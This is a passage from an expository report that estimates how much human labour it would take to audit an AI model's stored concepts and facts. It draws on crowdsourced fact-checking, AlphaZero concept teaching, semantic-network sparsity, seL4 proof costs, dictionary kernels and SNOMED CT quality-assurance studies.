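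The crowd was about as good as any single expert at finding errors, for roughly a quarter of the cost. One reason is that the experts often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.59 with one another and 0.58 with the crowd. An audit by one expert would therefore reach different verdicts depending on which expert did it.

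Mortensen found that crowd workers did best when the concepts were concrete, the statements were simply worded, and the terms were defined. Much of what an ordinary adult knows is suited to this kind of checking, but abstract concepts like "liability" are less so. Somebody also has to write the definitions and turn the database entries into plain sentences before the workers can start.

Using a crowd makes checking facts cheaper but doesn't necessarily reduce the hours of work. In *Combining machine learning, crowdsourcing and expert knowledge to detect chemical-induced diseases*, five workers judged each of 5,160 items, deciding whether a sentence said that a particular chemical caused a particular disease. The crowd finished within seven hours for $763.92, or about 15 cents per item. At that rate, checking 25 million facts would cost $3.7 million. Many people worked at once, so the seven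 hours don't measure the total labour. Recruitment also took some effort, since only 134 of the 290 people who took the entry quiz passed it.

Five workers may be too few for difficult material. *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature* mentions experiments on medical relations in which at least ten workers per sentence were needed for the best results. At 25 seconds per judgement, having ten people judge every fact in the reference case would take about 870 person-years.

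It would take less work to have two people review each fact and a third review only the 10% on which they disagree. That averages 2.1 reviews per fact, or about 182 person-years in total. But two reviewers can make the same mistake, in which case the third never checks the fact. Experts had already missed the errors in SNOMED CT once, so extra reviewers with the same training may add less than their number suggests.

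### Concepts that people don't have

All these reviewers could understand the concepts involved, though some might need to read a definition first. An AI system may also have concepts that no person has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player.

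The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations, which are the numbers that its neural network produces when it processes a position. They took a sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred and a worse sequence that it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfied

*v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t*

where *zₜ⁺* stands for the activations in the preferred sequence and *zₜ⁻* for those in the rejected one. Roughly speaking, *v* measures something that the better plan has more of. The search also favoured directions that used few of the network's units, so as to leave out irrelevant information.

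Most of the directions were no use for teaching, since some represented familiar ideas and others applied only to a single position. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

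Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each had a different set of three or four. They solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried four new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. All of them improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

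This is some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine's activations, but it is weak evidence about any particular concept. Each concept had only one student and four test puzzles, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

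The concepts were also hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and, several moves later, an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers say both plans improve White's pieces and exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but they acknowledge that this description may not capture the whole concept. After studying the concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles, having solved none of the first four.

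The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time, which the article doesn't give. Each concept involved 12 puzzles, counting the four shown again with solutions, so as a rough calculation, a concept would take two hours if each puzzle took ten minutes. Teaching one person 50,000 concepts at that rate would take 50 person-years. At a little over 17 minutes per puzzle, it would take as long as checking all 25 million facts at Gao's rate.

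A model as broad as a person's would probably share many of its concepts with people, so the real figure could be much lower. If a tenth of the 50,000 were new to humans, studying them all would take about five person-years. But this leaves out the work of finding the concepts and preparing the puzzles, and two hours may not be enough to learn a concept well. New concepts are also hard to pass on. A reviewer who recognises a unit as "debt" can explain it to others with that word, but a grandmaster who has half learned a new chess idea can't do that, so every other reviewer who needs the concept may have to study the puzzles too.

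Chess also makes it unusually easy to tell whether someone has learned a concept, because the researchers could compare each answer with the move chosen by AlphaZero, which is known to play better than people. Auditors would have no such answer key for a model's unfamiliar concept about friendship or inflation. They could test whether a reviewer had learned to predict when the model would use the concept, but that wouldn't show whether the model was right to use it.

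## Whether the work grows with the number of relations

An auditor who checks every concept and fact one at a time can still miss the effects of combining them. A set of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the items roughly quadruples the pairs. The 50,000 concepts in the reference case form about 1.25 billion pairs. Gao and colleagues estimated that validating a film fact takes 25 seconds. At that rate, looking at every pair would take about 4,300 person-years, 50 times as long as checking all 25 million facts.

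Larger combinations are too numerous for people to check. The same concepts form about 21 trillion groups of three, and checking them would take 72 million person-years. Comparing every pair of facts, instead of every pair of concepts, would take over a billion person-years.

Most pairs would take less than twenty-five seconds to review. A reviewer could dismiss "teaspoon" and "bankruptcy" at a glance, for example. But even at one second per pair, the job would take 174 person-years, twice as long as reading all the facts properly. The amount of work therefore depends heavily on whether an auditor has any reason to look at pairs.

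### What a combination can show

Suppose the world model of a household assistant contains two facts:

- The neighbours are away until Sunday.
- The neighbours keep a spare key under the blue flowerpot.

Both facts are true and useful. The first explains why nobody is answering the door, and the second helps a friend who has agreed to feed the cat. Together, they give a burglar a way into an empty house. A reviewer who read them on different days would probably approve both, and would be right to if the only question was whether each was true. To spot the danger, the reviewer has to ask what somebody could do with both facts. A third fact, such as that the neighbours' alarm is broken, would make the burglary easier still, so the same problem arises with groups of three.

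Looking at pairs can also reveal gaps. A model might contain correct entries saying that two medicines are each safe at the normal dose, but nothing about the danger of taking them together. Checking the stored facts would not reveal that gap, because they are all correct. Contradictions are less of a reason to compare pairs. If one entry gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and another has someone driving across it in 1925, at least one is wrong. A reviewer who checks each entry against good evidence should find the error anyway.

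### How many links concepts have

The main objection to the figure of 1.25 billion is that most pairs of concepts have no relation worth storing. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks* (2005), Steyvers and Tenenbaum measured how sparse the links are in three collections of English words.

The first collection came from an experiment in which more than 6,000 people saw cue words such as "cat" and wrote the first word that came to mind. Steyvers and Tenenbaum linked two words if at least two people had given one in response to the other. On average, a word was linked to 22 others, or 0.44% of the network. The second was the 1911 edition of Roget's thesaurus, which links words only to categories. The third was WordNet, which links words to their meanings and also links related words or related meanings, such as "maple" and "tree".

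| Network | Size | Average number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 5,018 words | 22 per word |
| Roget's thesaurus | 29,381 words, 1,000 categories | 1.7 per word, 49.6 per category |
| WordNet | 122,005 words and phrases, 99,642 meanings | 1.6 per word or phrase, 4.0 per meaning |

With 22 links per concept, the reference case would have 550,000 links, since each link joins two concepts. Checking them at 25 seconds each would take about two person-years.

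This assumes that a concept in a larger model still has about 22 links. If each of the 50,000 concepts were instead linked to 0.44% of the others, it would have 220 links, and checking all 5.5 million links would take 19 person-years. The gap widens as a model grows, because the work is proportional to the number of concepts if each has a fixed number of links, but to the square of that number if each is linked to a fixed percentage of the others.

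The number of links per concept seems closer to a fixed number than to a fixed share of all concepts. WordNet is many times larger than the association network but has fewer links per word, although the comparison is loose because the two record different relations. Steyvers and Tenenbaum propose that such networks grow when a new concept starts as a variation on an old one and takes over some of its links. Someone who learns the word "spaniel" would link it to some of the things already linked to "dog".

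A larger association study gives an upper limit on the number of links per word. In *The Small World of Words* (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2019), online volunteers typed the first three words that each cue word brought to mind. The final dataset has responses from 100 people to each of about 12,200 cues, so a cue can lead to at most 300 other words, about 2.5% of the network. The true average is lower because people often give the same answer. For instance, "beer" made up 85% of the first responses to "brewery". If each of the 50,000 concepts in the reference case led to 300 others, checking the links would take 52 person-years.

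The number of links depends on how researchers collect and count them. De Deyne and colleagues found that new words kept appearing as they gathered more responses, and that second and third answers added variety. The number also depends on which words are included. Wolfram Research's *Free Association Norms Network* (2019) includes the words people gave as responses as well as the cues, and has 72,176 links among 10,617 words, or about 14 per word. So 22 is a reasonable example but not a fixed number.

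### What word associations leave out

A link in an association network shows only that one word makes people think of another. The link between "dog" and "bone" could stand for the facts that dogs chew bones, bury them and have them in their bodies. Steyvers and Tenenbaum treated all links as unlabelled and equal, which suited their purpose but would not help someone checking facts much. If the reference case had only 550,000 links, each would have to stand for about 45 facts on average.

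People also leave out what is too obvious or dull to come to mind. Hardly anyone would respond to "dog" with "lungs", though nearly everyone knows that dogs have them. Dates, measurements and facts about three or more things, such as Austin being between Dallas and San Antonio, don't fit into a link between two words. Some of the links people do give may reflect familiar phrases more than knowledge about the world. De Deyne and colleagues found that people who answered "hop" with "skip" were very likely to give "jump" next.

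For these reasons, 550,000 is probably far too low a count of the relations a person knows, but the argument from sparsity doesn't depend on that count. Even if each of the 25 million facts in the reference case joined a different pair of concepts, they would cover only 2% of the 1.25 billion pairs.

These links also add nothing to the estimate for checking facts, because a stored relation between two concepts is itself a fact. Someone who has checked that dogs chew bones has already checked the link between "dog" and "bone". The 87 person-years estimated for the facts at Gao's rates therefore include the stored relations, whether there are half a million or 25 million. Any further work must come from combinations of facts.

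### The cost of checking interactions in software

Software verification provides some of the best evidence on how much work it takes to check interactions. Engineers write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program should do, and prove that the program meets it. A proof-checking program confirms each step.

One well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls the memory and hardware used by all the others. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, puts the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification at about 25 person-years. The usual figures for the proof alone are 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) points out that people wrote only 165,000 of those lines by hand, and that some of the work went into libraries that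 other projects can reuse. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years, or roughly 2.6 hours for each of about 8,500 lines of code.

Much of this time went into invariants, which are statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Any operation that moves or deletes an object could break this invariant, so the engineers had to show that no such operation does. They proved more than 150 invariants, most of which were related to others.

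Later changes to seL4 showed how much interactions add to the work of verification. When the team added a self-contained operation, updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions that the proofs of many other parts relied on.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large software proofs. Lemmas are the smaller statements that people prove on the way to a main result. For each lemma, they compared the number of different definitions in the statement with the number of lines needed to prove it. Proof length grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed about four times as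 much proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, had already found that labour rises in proportion to proof length. Together, the two results suggest that labour also grows with the square of the number of definitions.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) explains that the square-law pattern is usually much weaker unless researchers first leave out definitions that appear in the statement but not in its proof. Engineers planning a project would have to guess which definitions those are. The amount of proof needed for a statement of a given size also varied widely between projects. When other researchers tested about 200 collections of proofs in a public archive, the pattern fitted well in only about 50. Software proofs were the most common kind among the good fits, so the square law may describe programs better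 than it describes reasoning in general.

The blogger microkerneldude finds the pattern intuitive. To prove that a piece of code preserves an invariant, an engineer has to consider all the data that affects the code, and all the other code that can change the data. Both tend to grow with the system. This also explains why it should help to divide a system into independent parts, or modules. If the labour is proportional to *S*², where *S* is the size of the specification, then verifying *k* equal modules separately takes

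*k × (S/k)² = S²/k*

With ten modules, the work would in theory fall to a tenth. The real reduction would be smaller, because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original one, and somebody would have to prove that the modules work together. According to microkerneldude, seL4 would be very hard to divide because "almost everything is connected to everything else".

AI systems can now do much of the proof work. The system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by 79.8% on average. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify the whole of xv6, a Unix-like kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The project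 took 102 days, or about 0.8 person-years if both researchers worked eight hours every day. The proof doesn't establish all the same properties as the work on seL4.

The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it, because a proof checker confirms that it establishes the main theorem. The researchers still had to supply most of the ideas that kept the problem manageable. For example, the agents first reasoned about the file system in terms of the raw contents of the disk, and couldn't finish until the researchers made them reason about files and directories. People also have to judge whether the main theorem covers what they care about. So the number of interactions no longer determines how many hours people spend, as long as they can state exactly what a machine should check.

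### How far this applies to general knowledge

The comparison with software is weak for an audit of whether facts are true. One operation in a kernel can overwrite data that another needs, but whether whales are mammals doesn't depend on what the model contains about the price of bread. If every stored fact is strictly true and the system reasons validly, everything it deduces is true, however many facts it combines. An auditor who has checked the facts and the rules of reasoning therefore doesn't need to check the combinations.

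But much everyday knowledge is only usually true. A reviewer could reasonably accept "birds can fly" and "penguins are birds", and the system could then conclude that penguins can fly. Uncertainty also builds up when a conclusion depends on many facts. A model can therefore give poor answers even if reviewers would approve most of its contents.

Plans are more like software. Each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place, just as one kernel operation changes the data that others use. The systems that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have to prove that plans are safe, so the labour of proof could grow in the same way. The specification would also be harder to write, because a kernel's designers can say exactly which references are valid, while harm in everyday life is much harder to define. For example, someone who enters a house with the key under the flowerpot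 may be a burglar or a friend whom the neighbours have asked to feed the cat.

Dividing the facts by subject reduces the work, as it does with software, but comparing every pair within a subject is still impractical. The reference case has 500 facts per concept, which form about 125,000 pairs. Comparing facts only with others about the same concept would mean checking 6.2 billion pairs, which would take about 21,700 person-years at 25 seconds per pair. That is a tiny fraction of the billion person-years needed to compare all the facts with each other, but about 250 times as long as reading them one at a time. It would also miss any dangerous pair of facts that didn't share a concept.

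A reviewer who read all the facts about the neighbours in one sitting might notice the problem with the key without comparing every pair, which is another advantage of grouping facts by concept. But it would be risky to assume that reviewers do notice such problems, because the timing experiments with film facts and medical links didn't test this.

### Stored links and drawn consequences

Both sides of the argument about relations are partly right, because "relation" can mean a link that a model stores or a consequence that a system works out from what is stored. People can count the links in a knowledge base, and could in principle count those in a learned model if they knew how to read it, but there is no fixed number of consequences to count.

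A model that stores the locations of 5,000 towns can work out 12.5 million distances between them, even if it doesn't store any. Some facts have no limit on what can be derived from them. For example, a system that stores the rule that every whole number has a next one can keep deriving new numbers for as long as it runs. The number of consequences a system draws depends on what people ask it and how long it reasons. An auditor can therefore read all the stored facts but not everything that follows from them.

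Sparse links don't prevent this. In the association network, any two of the 5,018 words are at most five links apart, and the average is three. The number of possible chains of links also rises quickly with the length of the chain. The table shows how many chains there would be in the reference case if every concept had 22 links.

| Links in the chain | Number of chains | Labour at 25 seconds per chain |
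|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550,000 | 2 person-years |
| 2 | 11.6 million | 40 person-years |
| 3 | 243 million | 840 person-years |
| 4 | 5.1 billion | 17,700 person-years |

Each extra link in a chain multiplies the number of chains by 21. Real networks would have even more chains, because a great many run through hub words such as "money", "food" and "good", which have far more links than average.

Most of these chains don't lead to a conclusion. Steyvers and Tenenbaum show a chain of four links from "volcano" to "ache", but people can't infer much about aches from what they know about volcanoes. The table therefore gives the number of places where an auditor might have to look. The number of useful inferences is much smaller, but nobody knows in advance which few chains lead to them.

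### Which audits need to cover consequences

An audit that only names the concepts in a learned model doesn't need to cover consequences, though the stored links can suggest labels, as in Byrnes's proposal.

An auditor has to read the stored links to check whether each fact is true, so the work grows in proportion to the number of links. In the reference case, the auditor would have to check 25 million facts, not 1.25 billion pairs. The auditor should also check how the system handles exceptions, so that it doesn't conclude, for example, that penguins can fly.

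Which errors to sample when measuring an average error rate depends on how people use the model. If they use it to look things up, a sample of stored facts is enough. If they rely on it to reason, a low error rate among the facts could be misleading, and it would be better to sample the conclusions the system has reached in real use. The number of possible conclusions doesn't matter here, because the sample comes from a finite record of what the system did.

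Of the four purposes, only ruling out rare harmful items requires an auditor to consider every consequence that might matter, including those the system has never drawn. Reading every stored fact wouldn't be enough, because each of the two facts about the neighbours would pass on its own. It is more practical to start with a harmful outcome, such as someone entering a house without permission, and work backwards to the facts that would make it possible. Software could do much of the searching, and where people can define the outcome precisely, a proof could cover every combination. The human work would then depend mainly on the number of outcomes to define and suspicious combinations to review. The audit would still miss any harmful outcome that nobody had listed.

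## How compositional structure reduces the number of items to check

Combining facts can add to the work of an audit or reduce it. If a model builds many of its concepts and facts from fewer parts by general rules, an auditor may be able to check the parts and the rules and skip much of what follows from them. Defining some concepts in terms of others mainly saves work on concepts. Passing facts down from general concepts to specific ones saves work on facts. Using one entry for a person or place in many facts mostly saves work on corrections.

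### Defining most concepts from a few

Someone who doesn't know the word "Schadenfreude" can learn it from the definition "glee at another's misfortune" if they know what glee and misfortune are. They can look up "misfortune" too, but they can't learn every word this way, because definitions eventually lead back to one another. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) works out how many words a person must already know to learn all the others from their definitions.

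They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They removed the words that don't appear in any definition. This left other words unused, so they removed those too, and continued until no unused words were left. They call the remaining words the kernel.

For example, suppose a tiny dictionary defines a puppy as a young dog, a dog as an animal that barks, and barking as making the sound of a dog. Suppose the reader already knows the other words. "Puppy" can be removed because no definition uses it. "Dog" and "bark" remain because each helps to define the other. But a reader who has heard a bark can work out what a dog is, so only one of the two has to be learned from experience. The smallest sufficient set therefore needs at least one word from every such circle of definitions.

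Finding that set is a hard computing problem. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues solved it for two smaller dictionaries and came close for two larger ones after several days of computation.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge International Dictionary of English | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
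| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The kernels contain 7% to 12% of the words, and the smallest sets only 1.3% to 1.5%. Each dictionary has a huge number of different smallest sets, so no particular list of words is essential.

The same percentages of the 50,000 concepts in the reference case would be about 640 to 760 concepts. Interpreting only these from scratch could save a lot of work on a learned model whose units have no labels. Suppose an auditor needs 3.4 hours to interpret a unit from scratch, as long as each entry in *Webster's Third* took to edit, but only five minutes if they already understand the concepts that define it. Interpreting 750 concepts from scratch and the rest in five minutes each would take about 3.3 person-years, instead of 84 if the auditor interpreted all of them from scratch.

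That is probably too optimistic. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order, so their method treats "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" as the same. The chains of definitions can also be long, up to 12 steps from the kernel in WordNet, and a misunderstanding at an early step could affect every later one.

A model may also deviate from its own construction rules. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries were supposed to define every word using only 2,000 common ones, but the analysis found that some definitions used other words and some words had no definition.

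Defining a concept leaves most facts about it open. Someone who knows what a whale is may not know how long whales live. In a model that people can already read, checking facts takes nearly all the auditor's time, so the time saved on definitions hardly matters.

### Passing facts down from general concepts

If a knowledge base states that mammals feed their young on milk and that otters are mammals, software can conclude that otters feed their young on milk. Nobody has to write this down for each species. Cyc relies on this kind of inheritance, which is why Lenat thought one general rule could replace a million specific statements.

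SNOMED CT, the medical vocabulary, works in a similar way. In December 2025 it had more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). People write some of the relationships, and software infers others. For example, the entry for a tumour of the digestive system gives the digestive system as the tumour's site, and the entry for a malignant tumour of the digestive system inherits that site. *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT* explains that SNOMED CT uses a fairly simple logical language so that computers can draw these inferences efficiently.

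An auditor who has checked the general relationship can skip the inherited copies, but only if the "is a kind of" links are correct. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* found that the vocabulary classed alcoholic drinks as a kind of central depressant. A drink may contain a depressant, but it isn't one, so facts about depressant drugs could wrongly pass to beer and wine. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* points out that a missing link can leave relevant patients out of a search of medical records, while a wrong link can bring in irrelevant ones.

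Corrections can pass down the hierarchy as well. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology*, studied 513 biological processes in the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus that had no relationships apart from their place in the hierarchy. An expert judged that 232 of them should have had at least one other relationship. Of these 232, 68 had more specific concepts below them, including 117 concepts that were not among the 513. Adding the missing relationships to the 68 would automatically correct 55 of the 117.

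Editors had already added the relationships separately to the other 62, which they wouldn't have needed to do if someone had stated them once at the top. Inheritance saves the most work when errors are near the top of a hierarchy, but 164 of the 232 faulty concepts had nothing below them, so correcting one of those would fix nothing else.

The count of errors is also uncertain. The head of the thesaurus team at first confirmed only 99 of the 232 cases, but a later release added one of the proposed kinds of relationship to 129 of the 513 concepts.

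### Auditing groups of similarly built concepts

Auditors can also use structure to decide where to look first. In one method, software groups concepts that have exactly the same types of relationships, then divides each group according to its most general members. *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* applied this method to SNOMED CT's 1,696 concepts for medical specimens. The method produced 530 groups, 345 of which had a single member.

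A concept in a very small group has an unusual structure, often because somebody made a mistake. In January 2018, "tendon biopsy sample" was in a group by itself because its editors had classified it under "biopsy sample", which was too general. A year later, they had moved it under "soft tissue biopsy sample", which put it in a group of 22.

To test the method, an expert reviewed 100 specimen concepts without knowing which groups they came from. The expert found errors in 22.4% of concepts from groups of up to nine and 5.9% of those from larger groups. If these rates held for all 1,463 concepts eligible for the sample, an auditor could find about 81% of the faulty ones by checking only the 53% that are in small groups. But the expert found only 14 faulty concepts, and the researchers chose nine as the cut-off after seeing the results, so the true advantage of checking small groups may be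 smaller.

Other studies have looked for different warning signs, such as a concept with few or no relationships or one that belongs to several groups at once. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* (Halper, Perl and colleagues, 2017) surveys many of them.

| Concepts reviewed | Warning sign | Error rate with the sign | Error rate without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
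| SNOMED CT specimens | Group of nine or fewer | 22.4% | 5.9% | *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* |
| Cancer thesaurus, genes | Group of one or two | 86.7% | 57.6% | *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* |
| Cancer thesaurus, biological processes | No relationships | 45.2% | 13% | Zheng and colleagues |
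| SNOMED CT eye findings | Only one type of relationship | 43.8% | 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT specimens, 2009 | Member of several groups | 55% | 29% | Halper and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT bleeding conditions | Member of several groups | 39% | 9% | Halper and colleagues |

Concepts with a warning sign were 1.5 to 4.3 times as likely to contain errors, so an auditor with limited time would do well to start with them. But the other concepts also had many errors, especially the genes, so the method doesn't justify skipping them in a full audit. Halper and colleagues say the method has reduced the time experts spend, but they don't give a figure in hours.

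Auditors can also compare concepts with similar names. In *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, Agrawal (2018) examined 50 sets of similarly worded medical procedures, containing 146 concepts, and found inconsistencies in 29% of the concepts. In *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, software used the definitions and wording of SNOMED CT concepts to suggest 982 missing links in the hierarchy. Researchers checked 150 of the suggestions and found that 118 (79%) were right.

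The benefit may not last. Halper and colleagues report that the 2009 version of the specimen hierarchy had as many faulty concepts as the 2004 version, although SNOMED CT's editors had corrected the errors found in 2004. Some of the new errors came from the corrections and others came with newly added concepts.

### Correcting an entity once for all its facts

Suppose software reads an article about Paris, Texas, and links the name to the capital of France. Every fact it takes from the article about the town will then be wrong, and correcting the link could repair them all at once. However, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* that starting with entities that are likely to be wrong and appear in many facts can be worse than not reviewing entities at all.

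The researchers tested knowledge graphs that language models had extracted from documents. Each fact joined two entities by a relation, and either entity or the relation could be wrong. Only 27% to 53% of the facts that could be checked were right. For two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers also linked entities across documents, so that facts from many documents could share one entry.

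Lin and colleagues then simulated reviewers who always made the right correction. A fact review repaired everything wrong with one fact. An entity review repaired the entity wherever it appeared but left any other mistakes in those facts. In the main tests, the reviewers had a fifth of the budget needed to review every checkable fact. The researchers compared four ways of spending it:

- **Facts only.** Review the facts most likely to be wrong.
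- **Error rate times uses.** Value an entity review by the chance that the entity is wrong, multiplied by the number of facts that use it.
- **Separate estimates.** Estimate the chance of an error in each part of a fact, then multiply the probabilities to find how likely a repair is to make the whole fact correct.
- **Joint planning.** Estimate directly how likely different combinations of errors are, and choose the repairs that should leave the fewest wrong facts.

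The last three plans could include fact reviews as well as entity reviews. The table shows how many wrong facts remained in two sets of 500 documents that the researchers had not used to develop the plans.

| Document set and model | Facts only | Error rate times uses | Separate estimates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, Qwen | 4,057 | 4,251 | 3,987 | 4,005 |
| Test set, GPT-4.1 | 4,908 | 5,137 | 4,827 | 4,845 |
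| Second set, Qwen | 4,453 | 4,608 | 4,343 | 4,363 |
| Second set, GPT-4.1 | 4,987 | 5,216 | 4,896 | 4,900 |

When entities were ranked by error rate times number of uses, 3.98 to 4.74 percentage points more of the original errors remained than with joint planning, and 2.52 to 3.45 points more than with reviewing facts alone.

This happens because a fact can be wrong in two places. Suppose one entity appears in a single fact and has a 60% chance of being wrong, but whenever it is wrong, the fact's relation is wrong too. Another entity has a 40% chance of being wrong and appears in a single fact with no other possible errors. The simple ranking puts the first entity on top, but correcting it alone never makes its fact right, while correcting the second does so 40% of the time. In the development tests, 28% and 29% of the errors in the two cross-document graphs needed more than one repair,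 usually because both the link to an entity and the relation were wrong. Within single documents, the share was at most about 6%.

Separate estimates avoid this mistake because they credit the review of an entity only when the rest of the fact is likely to be right. They did slightly better than joint planning here, so an auditor may not need the more complicated model.

Even the better plans gained only 0.9 to 1.8 points over reviewing facts alone. The main difficulty was identifying which entities were wrong. In the development tests, a planner given a complete list of the errors gained 6.9 points from shared repairs on Qwen's graph and 4.1 on GPT-4.1's. Joint planning with estimated probabilities gained only about a fifth as much.

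Better error detection didn't always help either. Lin and colleagues asked a second language model whether the source document supported each fact. With a review budget of 30%, this check led to 22 to 60 more repairs on the held-out documents. With a budget of 20%, the gain was clear only for GPT-4.1's graph, at just over 30 repairs. With a budget of 10% in the development tests, nearly 99% of the facts already being chosen for review were wrong, so a better ranking could hardly improve the selection.

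Separate and joint planning kept their advantage in a further simulation where up to 30% of the repairs failed. The advantage was less consistent on DWIE, another collection of documents. With a 20% budget, separate estimates left 15 fewer errors than reviewing facts alone on Qwen's graph but five more on GPT-4.1's.

The results may not carry over to a broad model that is mostly correct, because its review queue would contain many more correct facts. The answer key was also unreliable. Two AI judges rated about 21% of Qwen's supposedly wrong facts and 16% of GPT-4.1's as supported by the documents. The study counted deleting a wrong fact as repairing it, so a graph could score well while losing information.

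Shared repair saves little reading for an auditor who has to check every fact. The reference-case estimate of 87 person-years is already based on reviewers identifying each concept only once. Shared repair would reduce the additional time needed to correct the errors they find.

### When checking the parts is not enough

General rules have exceptions. The rule that birds can fly, for example, fails for penguins. Zheng and colleagues report that in one audit, the head of the cancer thesaurus rejected a proposal to list the cell nucleus as the location of RNA processing because it was "not always true". Adding it could have passed the mistake on to more specific kinds of RNA processing.

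A model can also combine correct parts incorrectly. Lee and colleagues audited 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition of SNOMED CT, and one reviewer found possible problems in 38 of them. One concept was a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck using a contrast medium, which makes some tissues easier to see. Its definition had four groups of relationships, but three left out the contrast medium. An auditor who had checked "chest" and "contrast medium" separately would not have noticed the omission.

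Some entries have too little structure to check. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* cites a 2007 finding that 51% of SNOMED CT concepts had no stated difference from the more general concept above them. If an entry records only that one disease is a kind of another, an auditor can't tell from it how the two differ.

Moving an entry to another system can also remove the context that gave it meaning. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* gives the example of "pneumonia in other diseases classified elsewhere", which came from an older classification system. Readers could find out which diseases were classified elsewhere in that older system, but they can't in SNOMED CT, even though every word in the phrase is clear.

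Other combinations have features that people wouldn't expect from either part. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made "pet fish" a well-known example in 1981. A typical pet is a dog or cat, and a typical fish might be a cod or trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish or guppy. A model could represent both pets and fish accurately and still wrongly predict that a pet fish would enjoy being stroked.

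Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether a concept is a prototype, meaning a summary of what a typical member of a category is like. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore defend the standard objection that concepts can't be prototypes because prototypes aren't compositional. They argue that concepts must be compositional because people can form an endless supply of new ones.

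Osherson and Smith, and later Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, suggested that the failures were relatively unusual cases that would be hard for any theory of compositionality to handle. Another reply is to separate typicality from membership. As Hampton and Jönsson point out in *Typicality and Compositionality*, robins are more typical birds than ostriches, but both are undoubtedly birds. Similarly, anything that is both a pet and a fish is a pet fish, however unusual. Hampton and Jönsson themselves question whether concepts must be compositional. They argue that experiments have shown that a non-compositional approach explains people's typicality judgments very well.

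The distinction between membership and typicality is useful to an auditor even if this dispute is never settled. If all fish have gills, so do all pet fish, and nobody needs to check that separately. The auditor would still have to check what is typical of pet fish. Few of the 1.25 billion pairs of concepts form a familiar combination, though, so the auditor wouldn't have to read them all. If there were 100,000 familiar combinations with ten special facts each, checking those facts at 25 seconds apiece would take about 3.5 person-years.

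### Whether a learned model uses the rules

All these savings depend on how the model stores and uses information. Training can reward a model for correct predictions whether it applies a rule about mammals or stores separate facts about otters, seals and bats. The model might also store both and use the rule only in some situations. Checking the rule would then tell an auditor little about the model's answers on seals.

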